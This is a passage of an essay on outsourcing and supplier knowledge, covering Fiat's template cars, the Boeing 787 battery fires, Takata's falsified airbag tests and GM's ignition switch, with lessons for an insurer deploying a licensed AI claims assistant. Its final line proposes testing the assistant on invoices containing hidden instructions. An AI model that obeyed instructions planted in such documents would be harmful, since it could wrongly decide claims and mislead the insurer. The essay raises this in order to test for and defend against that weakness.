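Simulation had changed how Fiat worked. In about ten years, the number of prototypes it built for a new car fell from 215 to 24. Becker and Zirpoli argue that simulation and the template car reinforced each other, because engineers can rely more on a simulation once they have tested a similar system thoroughly on the template. That is plausible, but if so, nobody can tell how much of the saving came from each. A cleaner test would be the Giulietta, which replaced the Stilo as the template about ten years later, and the Dodge Dart, which Fiat derived from the Giulietta. But Zirpoli and Becker say only that the Dart's development time was similar to the Bravo's.

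Much else changed at Fiat in the same years. Under the old management, the purchasing department had the final say over suppliers, so engineers who developed a promising design with a supplier couldn't promise it any business. Whitford and Zirpoli attribute the recovery partly to a shift of power from purchasing to engineering after the crisis and the end of an alliance with General Motors in 2005. Fiat could also save money easily by sharing more parts between its cars, even if its engineers learned nothing. When the new chief technology officer took several of the cars apart, he found they had so little in common that they could have come from different companies.

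### Whether occasional work is enough

The case is better evidence for how Fiat lost its knowledge than for how it recovered it, because people at both Fiat and its suppliers described the loss. Managers who spoke in 2006 had some reason to blame a strategy their predecessors had chosen, but Becker and Zirpoli had warned before the recovery that Fiat was in danger of "hollowing out its knowledge-base". They argued that suppliers learned from every project they took over while Fiat did not, so the gap in knowledge would keep growing.

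The claim that occasional work is enough has much less support. Becker and Zirpoli reported in 2011 that Fiat also hired specialists, moved staff between its research centres and its engineering department, and cut the share of design it outsourced from 85% to about 50%. Fiat was then doing about half of its design itself, which is more than occasional work. The 2017 article nevertheless says Fiat recovered without bringing design back in-house, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

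The researchers also didn't measure what Fiat's engineers knew before and after a template project, or how quickly they forgot what they had learned. The interviews ended three years after the system began, whereas about ten years separated the Stilo from the next template of its type. To support the idea that a little in-house work preserves a skill, Zirpoli and Becker cite earlier research on manufacturers that both make and buy the same part. But the example they draw from it, that a little outsourcing gives a firm all the benefits of benchmarking, doesn't show this. The study also covers only one firm and doesn't compare it with a similar carmaker that kept outsourcing. Its results measure cost and speed, not whether Fiat became better at finding dangerous faults.

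Still, the idea is reasonable, and a deployer could try a version of it. The insurer might build one assistant itself from a model with downloadable weights, test it, put it into service and deal with its mistakes, then leave later assistants to vendors. The assistant would probably have to be a working product rather than an exercise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, by the same two researchers, suggests in a note that shadow engineering might not keep a firm's component knowledge up to date, and Fiat's templates were cars that it had to sell. The project would teach the insurer's staff how a model behaves when someone adapts it and connects it to other software, but very little about how the provider trained it. The insurer would also have to repeat the project far more often than Fiat did, because a solution that lasts for years in a car may last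 only months with a licensed model.

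## The Boeing 787 battery

The studies of carmakers offer little evidence about safety, but the Boeing 787 is a case where a supplier's part failed dangerously in service. In January 2013, batteries on two of the aircraft overheated. Investigators then published a detailed account of how Boeing came to believe the batteries were safe. Much of Boeing's evidence came from the company that made the batteries.

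### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, a 787 that Japan Airlines had owned for less than three weeks landed in Boston from Tokyo. The passengers and crew had left when cleaners noticed smoke in the rear cabin. A mechanic opened the equipment bay below and found flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity on the ground. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one suffered a minor burn.

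Nine days later, the pilots of an All Nippon Airways 787 got a smoke warning after climbing above 32,000 feet. They made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan, where four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. This time the main battery had failed. It was the same model as the battery that failed in the first incident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded US 787s, and regulators elsewhere followed. The FAA let them fly again in late April, once airlines had installed a modified battery.

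The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) that the Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells. The cell went into thermal runaway, in which heat drives chemical reactions that release more heat, and the runaway spread to the other seven cells. The NTSB could not establish what caused the short circuit because the heat had damaged the cells too badly.

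### The chain of suppliers and the safety case

In 2004 Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the part of the 787's electrical system that includes the batteries. With Boeing's agreement, Thales subcontracted the design and manufacture of the battery to GS Yuasa of Kyoto and the charger to Securaplane. GS Yuasa bought the battery's monitoring circuits from a fourth supplier. The battery was a black-box part, meaning that Boeing and Thales wrote the requirements and GS Yuasa did the detailed design. Boeing remained responsible for showing the FAA that the result was safe.

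No large airliner had yet used permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA decided that its existing rules did not cover them adequately. In 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787. One required the design to rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. The general hazard was already known, since the FAA had observed in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to thermal runaway than older types.

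Boeing's 2009 safety assessment distinguished between a battery venting with fire, which could destroy the aircraft, and venting without fire, which was hazardous but survivable. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it required protections that would make overcharging less likely than once in a billion flight hours. It expected an internal short circuit to cause only venting without fire, because it assumed that the affected cell would vent without damaging its neighbours.

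The assessment did not explicitly state or justify this assumption, although the rest of its analysis of short circuits depended on it. If the assumption was correct, a short circuit would produce some smoke, which the ventilation could remove; otherwise, the aircraft could have a battery fire that the protections against overcharging would do nothing to stop.

### The nail test

Boeing's main evidence that a short circuit would not spread was a test that GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. The company drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to short-circuit that cell. The cell vented smoke, and the cells next to it warmed up but did not vent.

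The test differed from real use in several ways. The battery's case is electrically grounded on the aircraft but was not in the test. GS Yuasa ran the test at a temperature typical of the equipment bay in flight, which Boeing put at 50 to 59°F, although the battery's maximum operating temperature was 158°F (70°C). The test battery was a preproduction unit, with different vents from the final design. The companies said they had run other nail tests, but had no records of them for the NTSB to examine. A single test in which the failure doesn't spread shows only, at 95% confidence, that failures spread no more than 95% of the time.

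After the fires, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company working for the NTSB, and Japan's transport safety board ran nail tests of their own.

| Who ran the test | Grounded? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the equipment bay | No |
| UL | Yes, by one wire | 52–57°F | No |
| UL | No | 158°F | Yes, to every cell |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
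| Japanese investigators | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | No | 86°F | No |

Six tests are too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding, and UL's grounded test left out some of the electrical paths on the real aircraft. But the failure spread in both hot batteries and in neither of the cooler, ungrounded ones. GS Yuasa's result was therefore probably genuine, and Boeing would probably have got the same reassuring result if it had repeated the test exactly.

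Whether the battery is grounded depends on how Boeing installs it. GS Yuasa knew far more about the cells, but Boeing knew how it would connect the battery and what maximum temperature it had specified. Boeing's engineers reviewed the test results, so they were well placed to notice that the test did not match the aircraft. But they could not have seen why the mismatch mattered without also knowing how a failing cell behaves when current can escape through the case. Takeishi found that component and architectural knowledge are partly intertwined in cars, and the same seems true of the 787 battery.

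In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at Securaplane. Investigators never established the cause, but they suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and another had then been overcharged. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, most likely because repeated deep discharging and fast recharging had caused an internal short circuit. GS Yuasa and Thales changed the design after each event, mainly to prevent charging mistakes.

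At a hearing in 2013, a Boeing representative cited the 2009 event as one of several in which a failure had not spread. The NTSB did not accept it as confirmation, because nobody had designed that test to find out whether failures spread. The two events also gave Boeing some reason to doubt that internal short circuits would be extraordinarily rare, although both batteries had been through abnormal charging and so are a poor guide to the failure rate in service.

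### A failure rate from 14,000 other cells

Boeing predicted that a cell in the 787's battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The figure came from GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of a similar design in service. None had failed, so GS Yuasa used probabilistic methods to estimate how high the failure rate might still be.

The simplest such method is known as the rule of three. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

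(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The same rule gave the 1% limit on the insurer's error rate after 300 faultless claims. For 14,000 cells, the limit is about one failure in 4,700 cells.

Calculating a rate per hour also requires knowing how long the cells had been in use. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in 10 million hours requires 30 million hours without a failure. For a battery with eight cells, that is 240 million cell-hours, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years of continuous use. So the industrial record could have been long enough to support the prediction. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal practice for parts made by controlled processes and used under similar stresses.

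By the day of the second failure, the 787 fleet had flown 51,662 hours. Two failures in that time is a rate of one every 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. Two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is nearly 50 times the prediction. If the prediction had been right, the probability of two or more failures in so few hours would have been about 1 in 75,000.

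Chance in the industrial sample does not explain the gap either. The 50 aircraft then in service had about 800 of these cells, counting both batteries on each. If the true failure rate had been the highest that the rule of three allows, and the industrial cells had been in service at least as long as the 787's, the expected number of failures among the 800 would have been about 0.17. The probability of two or more would have been about 1%. The 787's cells must have been more likely to fail than the industrial ones, because of either how they were made or how the aircraft used them.

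The rule of three doesn't account for a difference like this, because n is only a count of trials. Whoever applies the rule has to show separately that the trials resemble the intended use. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two uses. For example, it pointed out that only the aircraft would expose the cells to changes in altitude. GS Yuasa acknowledged that the chemistry also differed somewhat, but argued that this would affect the severity of a failure, not its probability.

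The trials also have to be independent. All eight cells in the Boston battery came from one production lot, and a defect in a lot can affect many cells at once. If the industrial cells also came in large lots, 14,000 of them counted as fewer than 14,000 independent trials. A provider that tells the insurer about millions of trouble-free conversations is offering similar evidence, since few of them will have been about flooded kitchens.

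### A temperature limit from an older technology

Boeing set the battery's maximum operating temperature at 158°F, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. When UL slowly heated the 787's cells in an insulated chamber, they began to heat themselves at 144°F. A cell that stays above that temperature for long enough can go into thermal runaway, so the NTSB judged Boeing's limit inappropriate for the cell materials.

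France's air accident investigators, the BEA, disputed the lower figure in comments appended to the NTSB's findings. They argued that UL's instrument could not reliably measure the slow heating recorded near 144°F, and that the first reliable reading for a fully charged cell was at 185°F (85°C), which is above Boeing's limit. The BEA's technical adviser, Thales, had an interest in the outcome, but the objection is serious because UL's own results show the heating becoming appreciably faster only above 176°F.

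So 144°F may be too low. But a limit carried over from a different battery chemistry still needed its own justification, and GS Yuasa's tests did not provide a good one. The company had heated some cells until they vented and held others at lower temperatures, possibly too briefly to reveal slow damage. Every cell failed in UL's nail test at 158°F, and that result doesn't depend on the disputed measurement.

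The specification also lacked a more basic requirement for what the battery must do if one cell went into thermal runaway, so nobody had to test for that before the FAA approved the aircraft. GS Yuasa and Boeing each inspected early production batteries against the requirements, and the batteries passed. A buyer whose specification is incomplete may feel reassured when a part meets it.

### What the auditors looked at

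Boeing did not audit GS Yuasa before the fire. It relied on Thales, which audited GS Yuasa in June 2011 and September 2012. Thales found 11 discrepancies, which GS Yuasa corrected, but none directly concerned how GS Yuasa made the cells. Boeing did have an inspector at GS Yuasa, whose contract limited the job to checking agreed items against minimum quality standards. The inspector had to report any problem to a Boeing representative in the United States, who would then raise it through Thales.

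The FAA had not audited GS Yuasa either. The FAA's Seattle office considered the battery non-critical because it was part of a redundant system, so the agency's automated process for choosing which suppliers to evaluate did not select the company.

NTSB investigators who visited the factory after the fire had concerns about how the cells were made and inspected. Workers wound the electrodes into a cylinder and then flattened it, which wrinkled the foil. Welding produced metal particles close to open cells. GS Yuasa scanned finished cells for defects, but at a resolution too low to show individual layers of the winding, and it did not know that its scans might miss debris. Wrinkles and debris can both lead to short circuits, although the BEA objected that nobody had found debris in the failed battery or proved that the wrinkles did harm.

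More audits might not have helped much. After the fire, Boeing sent a team to Thales, GS Yuasa and the maker of the monitoring circuits, and the team found 17 breaches of Boeing's requirements. Most of those at GS Yuasa concerned written procedures and failures to get approval for changes. An auditor who checks a factory against its own paperwork can confirm that everyone follows the procedure for flattening the windings without asking whether the windings should be flattened. The NTSB had help from battery specialists and had visited other manufacturers to see how they made their cells. A deployer that audits a provider without that kind of knowledge would probably learn only whether the provider follows its own rules.

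### An early warning about outsourcing

A Boeing engineer had warned about much of this 12 years earlier. In *Out-Sourced Profits*, Hart-Smith (2001) argued that outsourced work needs a more complete specification than in-house work, because engineers can't informally correct omissions as they go. He asked where the skill to write such specifications would come from once a company no longer did the work. He also wanted manufacturers to provide staff at their suppliers' sites to handle quality, supplier management and sometimes technical support. Without them, he wrote, a manufacturer could never do better than its least proficient supplier. Boeing's inspector in Kyoto had a much narrower job than Hart-Smith had recommended.

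But most of the paper is about money. Hart-Smith had come to Boeing from the aircraft maker Douglas, and he blamed outsourcing for Douglas's decline, because its subcontractors had made all the profits on the DC-10 airliner while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns. But he accepted that manufacturers had to buy engines, avionics and other systems, since they were no longer equipped to make them. He was mainly concerned with the aircraft's structure, so he anticipated the 787's assembly problems better than its battery fires.

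According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003), Boeing staff emailed the paper around and posted it on factory noticeboards, while a Wall Street analyst called it "more of a rant than anything". Boeing was then outsourcing about 64% of the work on its aircraft by value, and planned to outsource more on the 787. Its vice president for manufacturing and quality said that Boeing would keep its core knowledge and its role as "the large-scale systems integrator", much as Fiat's managers had expected to specialise in the architecture of the car.

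As at Fiat, some of the suppliers' parts did not fit together, according to a Los Angeles Times column quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. Boeing had expected the 787 to enter service by 2008, but delivered the first one in September 2011. *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013) describes how Boeing regained control. It brought some of the partners' staff together, set up a central support centre, took back some of the suppliers' work and used its bargaining power to make partners cooperate. It wanted to see what its partners were doing and which of them knew what. These measures may have helped little with the battery, since Boeing still relied on Thales to oversee GS Yuasa.

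Boeing has since bought back one of the largest suppliers of its aircraft structures. In 2005 it sold its plant in Wichita, Kansas, which became Spirit AeroSystems. AIN (2006) reported that Spirit would deliver the 787's nose section with all its systems installed. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to buy Spirit, six months after a panel blew out in flight from a 737 Max whose fuselage Spirit had built. Boeing said the purchase would align the two companies' production systems and their work on safety and quality, and completed it in December 2025. Boeing had once done this work itself, so the purchase resembles Fiat's attempt to recover its knowledge more than it resembles the battery case.

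### Whether outsourcing was to blame

Boeing had never been able to make lithium-ion aircraft batteries. In Fine and Whitney's terms, it depended on GS Yuasa for knowledge from the start. GS Yuasa designed and made the cells, but it also failed to foresee what would happen. Boeing might well have made the same mistake with a battery of its own. The NTSB considers outsourcing sound if someone verifies every aspect of the design, manufacture and certification. Flight International likewise blamed the way Boeing outsourced, which gave responsibility for design and quality to companies unused to it.

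The technology was also new to large airliners. Takeishi's study suggests that buyers most need component knowledge when a technology is new, which is also when that knowledge is hardest to get. But novelty doesn't excuse the safety assessment. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it had used called for extra caution in the analysis or the design where data were limited and an assumption was critical. Boeing had one documented nail test and a failure rate from cells used for a different purpose, which should have been reason enough for caution.

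The FAA missed the hazard too, and the NTSB cited both Boeing's failure and the FAA's in its finding of probable cause. The FAA's failure to spot the hazard would be stronger evidence that it was hard to see if the agency had examined the battery independently. But its engineers reviewed an assessment based on the suppliers' data, and some of the reviewers acting for the FAA were Boeing employees. They all started from the same evidence, with the same assumption left unstated. The NTSB had already recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts for new technology.

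In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing reported that the 787 was "soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level". The two organisations were judging their own work, and they assessed the design, manufacture and assembly of the aircraft as a whole, which could be sound even if the battery was badly specified. The team also recommended that Boeing make sure its suppliers fully understood their responsibilities and followed industry standards for inspectors.

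Boeing's response to the fires suggests that it could have judged the battery better than it did. Within about three months of the fires, Boeing and its contractors had designed a modified battery system that the FAA accepted, and they ran more than 40 kinds of laboratory and aircraft test during the investigations. Boeing was motivated by a grounded fleet and had far more money than most AI deployers, but it did not have to become a battery manufacturer to do this work. The case is therefore weak evidence that outsourcing destroys knowledge, but much better evidence that a capable buyer can accept a supplier's reassurance without checking whether the supplier's tests match the buyer's own use.

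### Containing a failure that nobody could explain

Since nobody knew what had caused the short circuits, Boeing could not be sure of preventing them. It made changes to reduce the risk, including lowering the charging voltage and adding insulation between the cells. It also put the battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times article *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire*, the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said that some people would be more comfortable with "a proper root cause analysis".

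In January 2014 a cell in one of the modified batteries overheated and vented on a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport. According to preliminary information, the enclosure kept the escaped liquid inside. The redesign had not eliminated cell failures, but Boeing had used its knowledge of the aircraft to compensate for gaps in everyone's understanding of the cell.

A deployer can try the same approach. The insurer could let its assistant approve small claims but send every refusal to a human adjuster, which would limit the harm from a wrong refusal whatever its cause. But the adjuster is a less dependable barrier than a steel box. A burning battery is easy to recognise, whereas a wrong refusal may come with a plausible explanation, and an adjuster who has seen hundreds of correct refusals may simply confirm the wrong one.

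## Takata airbags and the General Motors ignition switch

GS Yuasa's nail test was probably genuine, but Boeing was wrong to rely on it because it did not match the aircraft. Carmakers that bought airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata had a harder problem, because Takata falsified the test results it sent them. Some of its airbags burst when they deployed and threw metal fragments at people in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States by September 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024).

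General Motors (GM) had nearly the opposite problem with an ignition switch from Delphi, which had been GM's parts division until 1999. Delphi told GM that the switch was below specification, and GM used it anyway. GM then took years to work out that the switch could disable a car's airbags.

### How the propellant degraded

An airbag inflator is a steel canister of solid propellant. In a crash the propellant burns in a fraction of a second, and the gas fills the bag. Around 2000 Takata began selling inflators that used ammonium nitrate as the main propellant. According to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, this made inflators smaller and cheaper and their fumes less toxic. Ammonium nitrate is unstable, so Takata used a modified form that was supposed to be safe.

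The *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), which ten carmakers commissioned from the aerospace company Orbital ATK, found that a rupture needed three conditions at once: the propellant had no drying agent, the inflator went through years of hot and cold cycles with moisture present, and its casing let in humid air. One rubber seal sat where the factory crimped the casing, and a crimp at the limit of the permitted size could leave the seal uncompressed.

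As the car heated and cooled, moisture moved in and out of the pressed propellant wafers, which slowly swelled. Their chemistry did not change, but connected pores opened inside them. In a crash, hot gas entered these pores and lit the inside of the wafers as well as the surface. The propellant then produced gas faster than the vents could release it, and the canister burst.

Orbital ATK describes the burning rate with a standard formula:

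r = aPⁿ

Here r is the burning rate, P is the pressure, and a and n depend on the propellant. Near the top of the normal pressure range, n is about 0.5 for new propellant. Suppose that gas escapes in proportion to the pressure. The pressure then settles where production equals escape, which gives

P ∝ A^(1/(1−n))

where A is the burning surface. If n is 0.5, 20% more surface raises the pressure by 44%. If n is 0.8, the same increase raises it by about 150%. A real inflator fires too quickly for the pressure to settle, so these figures only illustrate why a porous wafer is so dangerous. But Orbital ATK's own modelling found that a rise in n from 0.5 to 0.8, which could result from porous burning, was enough to reach bursting pressure.

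A buyer could easily have missed all this. Chemical analysis of old propellant would have found the expected ingredients, the inflators passed a standard helium leak test, and the degradation took years. The failure rate also depended on the car's model and where it had been. When investigators fired inflators returned from one car model in Florida, 8.3% of those from Miami-Dade County failed, compared with 1.6% of those from Duval County in the north. One version of the inflator failed in 188 of 6,452 tests when it came from one model, and in none of 9,264 when it came from another. Differences in the inflators' ages may explain some of that gap, but Orbital ATK also found that some cars get hotter inside than others. Judging the risk therefore required both Takata's knowledge of the propellant and the carmakers' knowledge of their cars.

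### False test reports

The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Takata, signed in January 2017, describes the test results that carmakers received. Takata's American subsidiary tested each new design and then a sample from the production line. Carmakers typically required a passing report on the production sample before Takata could supply the part. Later, they often received results from regular tests of finished batches. The carmakers set the requirements and used Takata's reports to decide whether to buy.

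From about 2000 to 2015, Takata removed, altered or invented results in these reports. It concealed some ruptures, though most of the false data concerned the pressure or toxicity of the gas. Executives called the practice "XX-ing" the data. In 2005, a Takata engineer sent a vice president a memo listing eight changes to validation reports, according to a 2016 update by the Senate Commerce Committee staff. Some of the changes turned failures into passes. Senior executives knew about at least some of the falsification by 2009 but disciplined nobody until 2015.

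Takata admitted that the carmakers would not have bought the inflators as they were if they had seen the real data. Safety Research & Strategies (2017), a firm that investigates product safety, calls this nonsense. It cites an independent audit of Takata that Honda requested in 2015. The auditors found many examples of manipulated data, but no test pressures high enough to have caused an explosive rupture. They looked at only four designs used in Honda's cars, so their finding need not contradict Takata's admission that it hid ruptures.

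The audit raises the possibility that honest reports would not have been enough. Validation tests used new inflators, but the ruptures that led to most of the recalls came after years of heat and moisture. True results would have given carmakers good reason to distrust Takata, and perhaps to reject some designs, but might not have revealed that the propellant degraded with age. To find that out, a buyer had to know enough about the propellant to ask for tests of old inflators.

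### Seven explanations in twelve years

When inflators began to rupture on the road, the carmakers again relied largely on Takata to find out why. Takata's explanation changed repeatedly, according to the Senate staff's timeline.

| Year | Takata's explanation | Response in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Too much propellant in one inflator, in a BMW in Switzerland | None |
| 2004 | A bad seal or too much propellant, in a Honda in Alabama | Honda reported the incident to NHTSA |
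| 2007–2008 | Damp propellant made during a few weeks in 2000 | Honda recalled 3,940 cars |
| 2009–2010 | Low-density tablets from one press | Honda recalled about 440,000 cars, then more |
| 2013 | A press that had stopped rejecting bad tablets, and damp conditions at a Mexican plant | Recalls by several carmakers |
| 2014 | Incomplete batch records, with humidity as a possible factor | Wider recalls, some limited to humid regions |
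| 2015 | Years of exposure to heat and humidity | Defect reports on more than 33 million inflators |

Until 2014 Takata blamed the ruptures on manufacturing faults, so each recall covered only the inflators that might have been affected. NHTSA accepted this approach and closed an investigation in 2010 after concluding that Honda's recalls had the right scope. But inflators outside the suspect batches kept rupturing. An engineer who understood the propellant might have asked much earlier whether the design was at fault.

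Outside scientists were the first to come close to explaining the airbag failures. Safety Research & Strategies reports that Honda and Takata hired researchers from Pennsylvania State University in 2010. In 2012 the researchers published a warning that the propellant could burn much faster than expected when the pressure rose suddenly. In October 2014 NHTSA urged the carmakers to supplement Takata's tests with their own. That December, ten of them formed the Independent Testing Coalition, which hired Orbital ATK. The investigation took 13 months and more than 20,000 hours of work.

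In *Testimony of David Kelly*, Kelly (2018), who directed the project, told the Senate that the coalition was the first to establish the cause definitively, in March 2016. But a German research institute working for Takata had reached similar preliminary conclusions by May 2015. That month, Toyota reported that it had tested recovered inflators and that some were not airtight. So the carmakers were able to investigate the part with hired help, but most of that work began more than ten years after the first rupture.

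### One supplier, nineteen carmakers

Each carmaker saw only the ruptures in its own cars, while Takata heard about incidents from several customers. In 2010 Takata told NHTSA that it had sold no other carmaker inflators substantially similar to the ones Honda had recalled. In 2013 it reported possible defects in cars from six companies. The 2010 statement may have been accurate, because it concerned driver-side inflators and the 2013 report concerned passenger-side ones, but it gave other carmakers little reason to treat Honda's recalls as a warning about their own cars.

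NHTSA puts the eventual total of recalled inflators in the United States at about 67 million, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. By January 2021, companies had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of them, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Carrier Management reports that recalls worldwide covered more than 100 million vehicles. Some owners waited a long time for repairs because so many carmakers needed new inflators at once. In mid-2015, Takata was still making hundreds of thousands of replacement inflators a month that Senate staff thought might not remove the risk.

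Sharing a supplier also helped the carmakers once they worked together. Orbital ATK could compare the same inflator across different cars and climates, which no carmaker could have done as well with only its own returns. Deployers that license the same AI model are in a similar position. The insurer in the earlier example sees only its own wrong refusals, which may look like isolated errors, while the provider may get complaints from hundreds of customers. If deployers pooled their records, they would depend less on the provider to notice a pattern.

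### Who paid for the recalls

Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion: a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. Under the sentencing guidelines, the fine would have been at least $771 million, but Takata could not have paid that as well as the compensation. CBS News reported that Takata's lawyers acknowledged the company would have to be sold to fund the agreement. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, and a competitor bought most of the business in 2018.

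That left the carmakers with most of the cost. $850 million is about $13 for each of the 67 million inflators in the United States alone, which would hardly pay for a new inflator and the labour to fit it. Not knowing why the inflators failed had also weakened the carmakers' position earlier. It had delayed decisions on how they and Takata should share the costs, according to IndustryWeek's *Takata Airbag Failures Caused by Design, Chemistry, Climate*.

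The carmakers could not leave the recalls to Takata, because US law treats a defect in a factory-fitted part as a defect in the vehicle. The vehicle's manufacturer must notify owners and provide a free remedy, even if it took every reasonable precaution and the supplier lied. Insurance Journal (2014) notes that a manufacturer has to report a safety defect within five days, so what it knows affects when it must act, but ignorance does not excuse it from the repair. The rule is practical because a carmaker knows which cars contain the part, can trace their owners and has dealers who can replace it. It also protects owners when the supplier goes bankrupt.

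Compensation for injuries is a separate question, which new EU product liability rules also address. Plaintiffs in the American lawsuits over Takata's airbags alleged that Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Ford and BMW had known independently that the airbags were unsafe. The judge who sentenced Takata did not decide whether carmakers were culprits as well as victims.

The recalls show that a firm can take responsibility for a part whose safety it could not judge, provided it can afford to. Most of the carmakers Takata supplied were large enough to survive the cost. A small software company that sells a product built on a licensed model might go bankrupt before the model's provider did, and its legal duty to fix defects would then be worth little to its customers.

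### A switch that turned off the airbags

GM's ignition switch relied on a small spring-loaded plunger to hold the key in the "run" position. GM specified a torque of 20 newton-centimetres, give or take 5, to turn the key. In February 2002 a Delphi engineer reported torque as low as 9.5. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes the exchange that followed. The Delphi engineer warned that a stronger switch might crack, wear out early or have electrical problems. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for what he called "the switch from hell", told Delphi to leave it alone if the change would destroy it.

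GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash.

In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that GM's engineers had known about the stalling from the start but had not considered it a safety issue. The engineers who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key slipped, so they debated whether a repair was worth the cost. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives heard at a 2014 hearing that GM had decided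 none of the solutions was "an acceptable business case".

Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that GM had a committee with members from different vehicle systems so that they could recognise whether a problem in one affected another. In March 2005 engineers showed the committee two possible "best solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. GM had already sent a notice, only to dealers, that mentioned stalling and told them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings.

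GM had access to the necessary knowledge of how the car's parts affected one another, since it had designed the car and employed people who knew how the airbags worked. But putting specialists on the same committee did not ensure that anyone asked which other systems shut off when the engine did.

### A new switch with an old number

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch. According to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), the change cost 90 cents a part, plus about $400,000 for tooling. He did not give the new switch a new part number.

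By 2007 GM staff had begun to notice that airbags were failing to deploy in Cobalts. They also saw that the accident data differed greatly before and after the 2008 model year. A change in the switch would have explained the difference, but the part number indicated that the switch had not changed. When GM's investigators asked DeGiorgio in 2009, he denied changing it. He later repeated the denial under oath and told Valukas's team that he did not remember authorising the change.

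MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that a state trooper and a team from Indiana University, all outside GM, had connected the switch to the airbags by 2007. The trooper's report was in GM's own files. Only in 2013 did GM accept that the switch had changed, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart an old switch and a new one and compared them. GM then took ten months to announce a recall, which grew to about 2.6 million cars. In a letter to NHTSA about the wider recall, General Motors (2014) stated that the switch might not meet its specification. Delphi had reported the low torque 12 years earlier.

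The part number mattered because people who had never seen the switch used it to identify the version. If an AI provider changes a model without changing its name, a deployer has the same difficulty explaining why the error rate has changed.

Counts of the deaths linked to GM's ignition switch vary. GM had acknowledged 15 by September 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths, along with 275 serious injuries. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, matching the higher figure.

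The Center for Auto Safety disputes Valukas's account in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, arguing that GM did not need to know about the airbags to recognise a safety defect. Stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls across the industry, and GM had lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect. The engineers may have underestimated the danger because they did not know about the airbags, but they already had enough information to treat stalling as dangerous.

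Ignorance is an even weaker explanation for GM's conduct after 2011, when its outside lawyers warned it about punitive damages. According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, GM admitted that it hid the defect from NHTSA and the public from the spring of 2012 until February 2014.

### What more knowledge would have prevented

Carmakers with better knowledge of airbag components could have kept Takata's inflators out of many cars. Safety Research & Strategies notes that patents and scientific papers had already described the dangers of the propellant. It also cites a New York Times report that engineers at Autoliv, a competing supplier, examined Takata's design in the late 1990s and judged the propellant too dangerous to copy. Autoliv reportedly warned GM and other carmakers. A carmaker with its own propellant specialists could have assessed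 that warning, then refused the design or demanded a drying agent and tests of aged inflators. It would also have had to accept a higher price, because Takata's airbags were several dollars cheaper.

Knowing how the propellant failed would also have made testing far easier. By the rule of three, about 35 tests of the inflators from Miami-Dade would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For another version of the inflator in a less affected car, where 14 of 30,190 failed, the same chance would have required about 6,500 tests. A carmaker that knew to test old inflators from hot, humid places could have found the problem in a few dozen tests, without relying on Takata's reports. This would not have protected the earliest buyers, because the inflators had to age first, but it could have led to the large recalls years earlier.

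Similarly, testing the insurer's claims assistant on a few invoices with hidden instructions might reveal a fault that thousands of randomly chosen claims would not.

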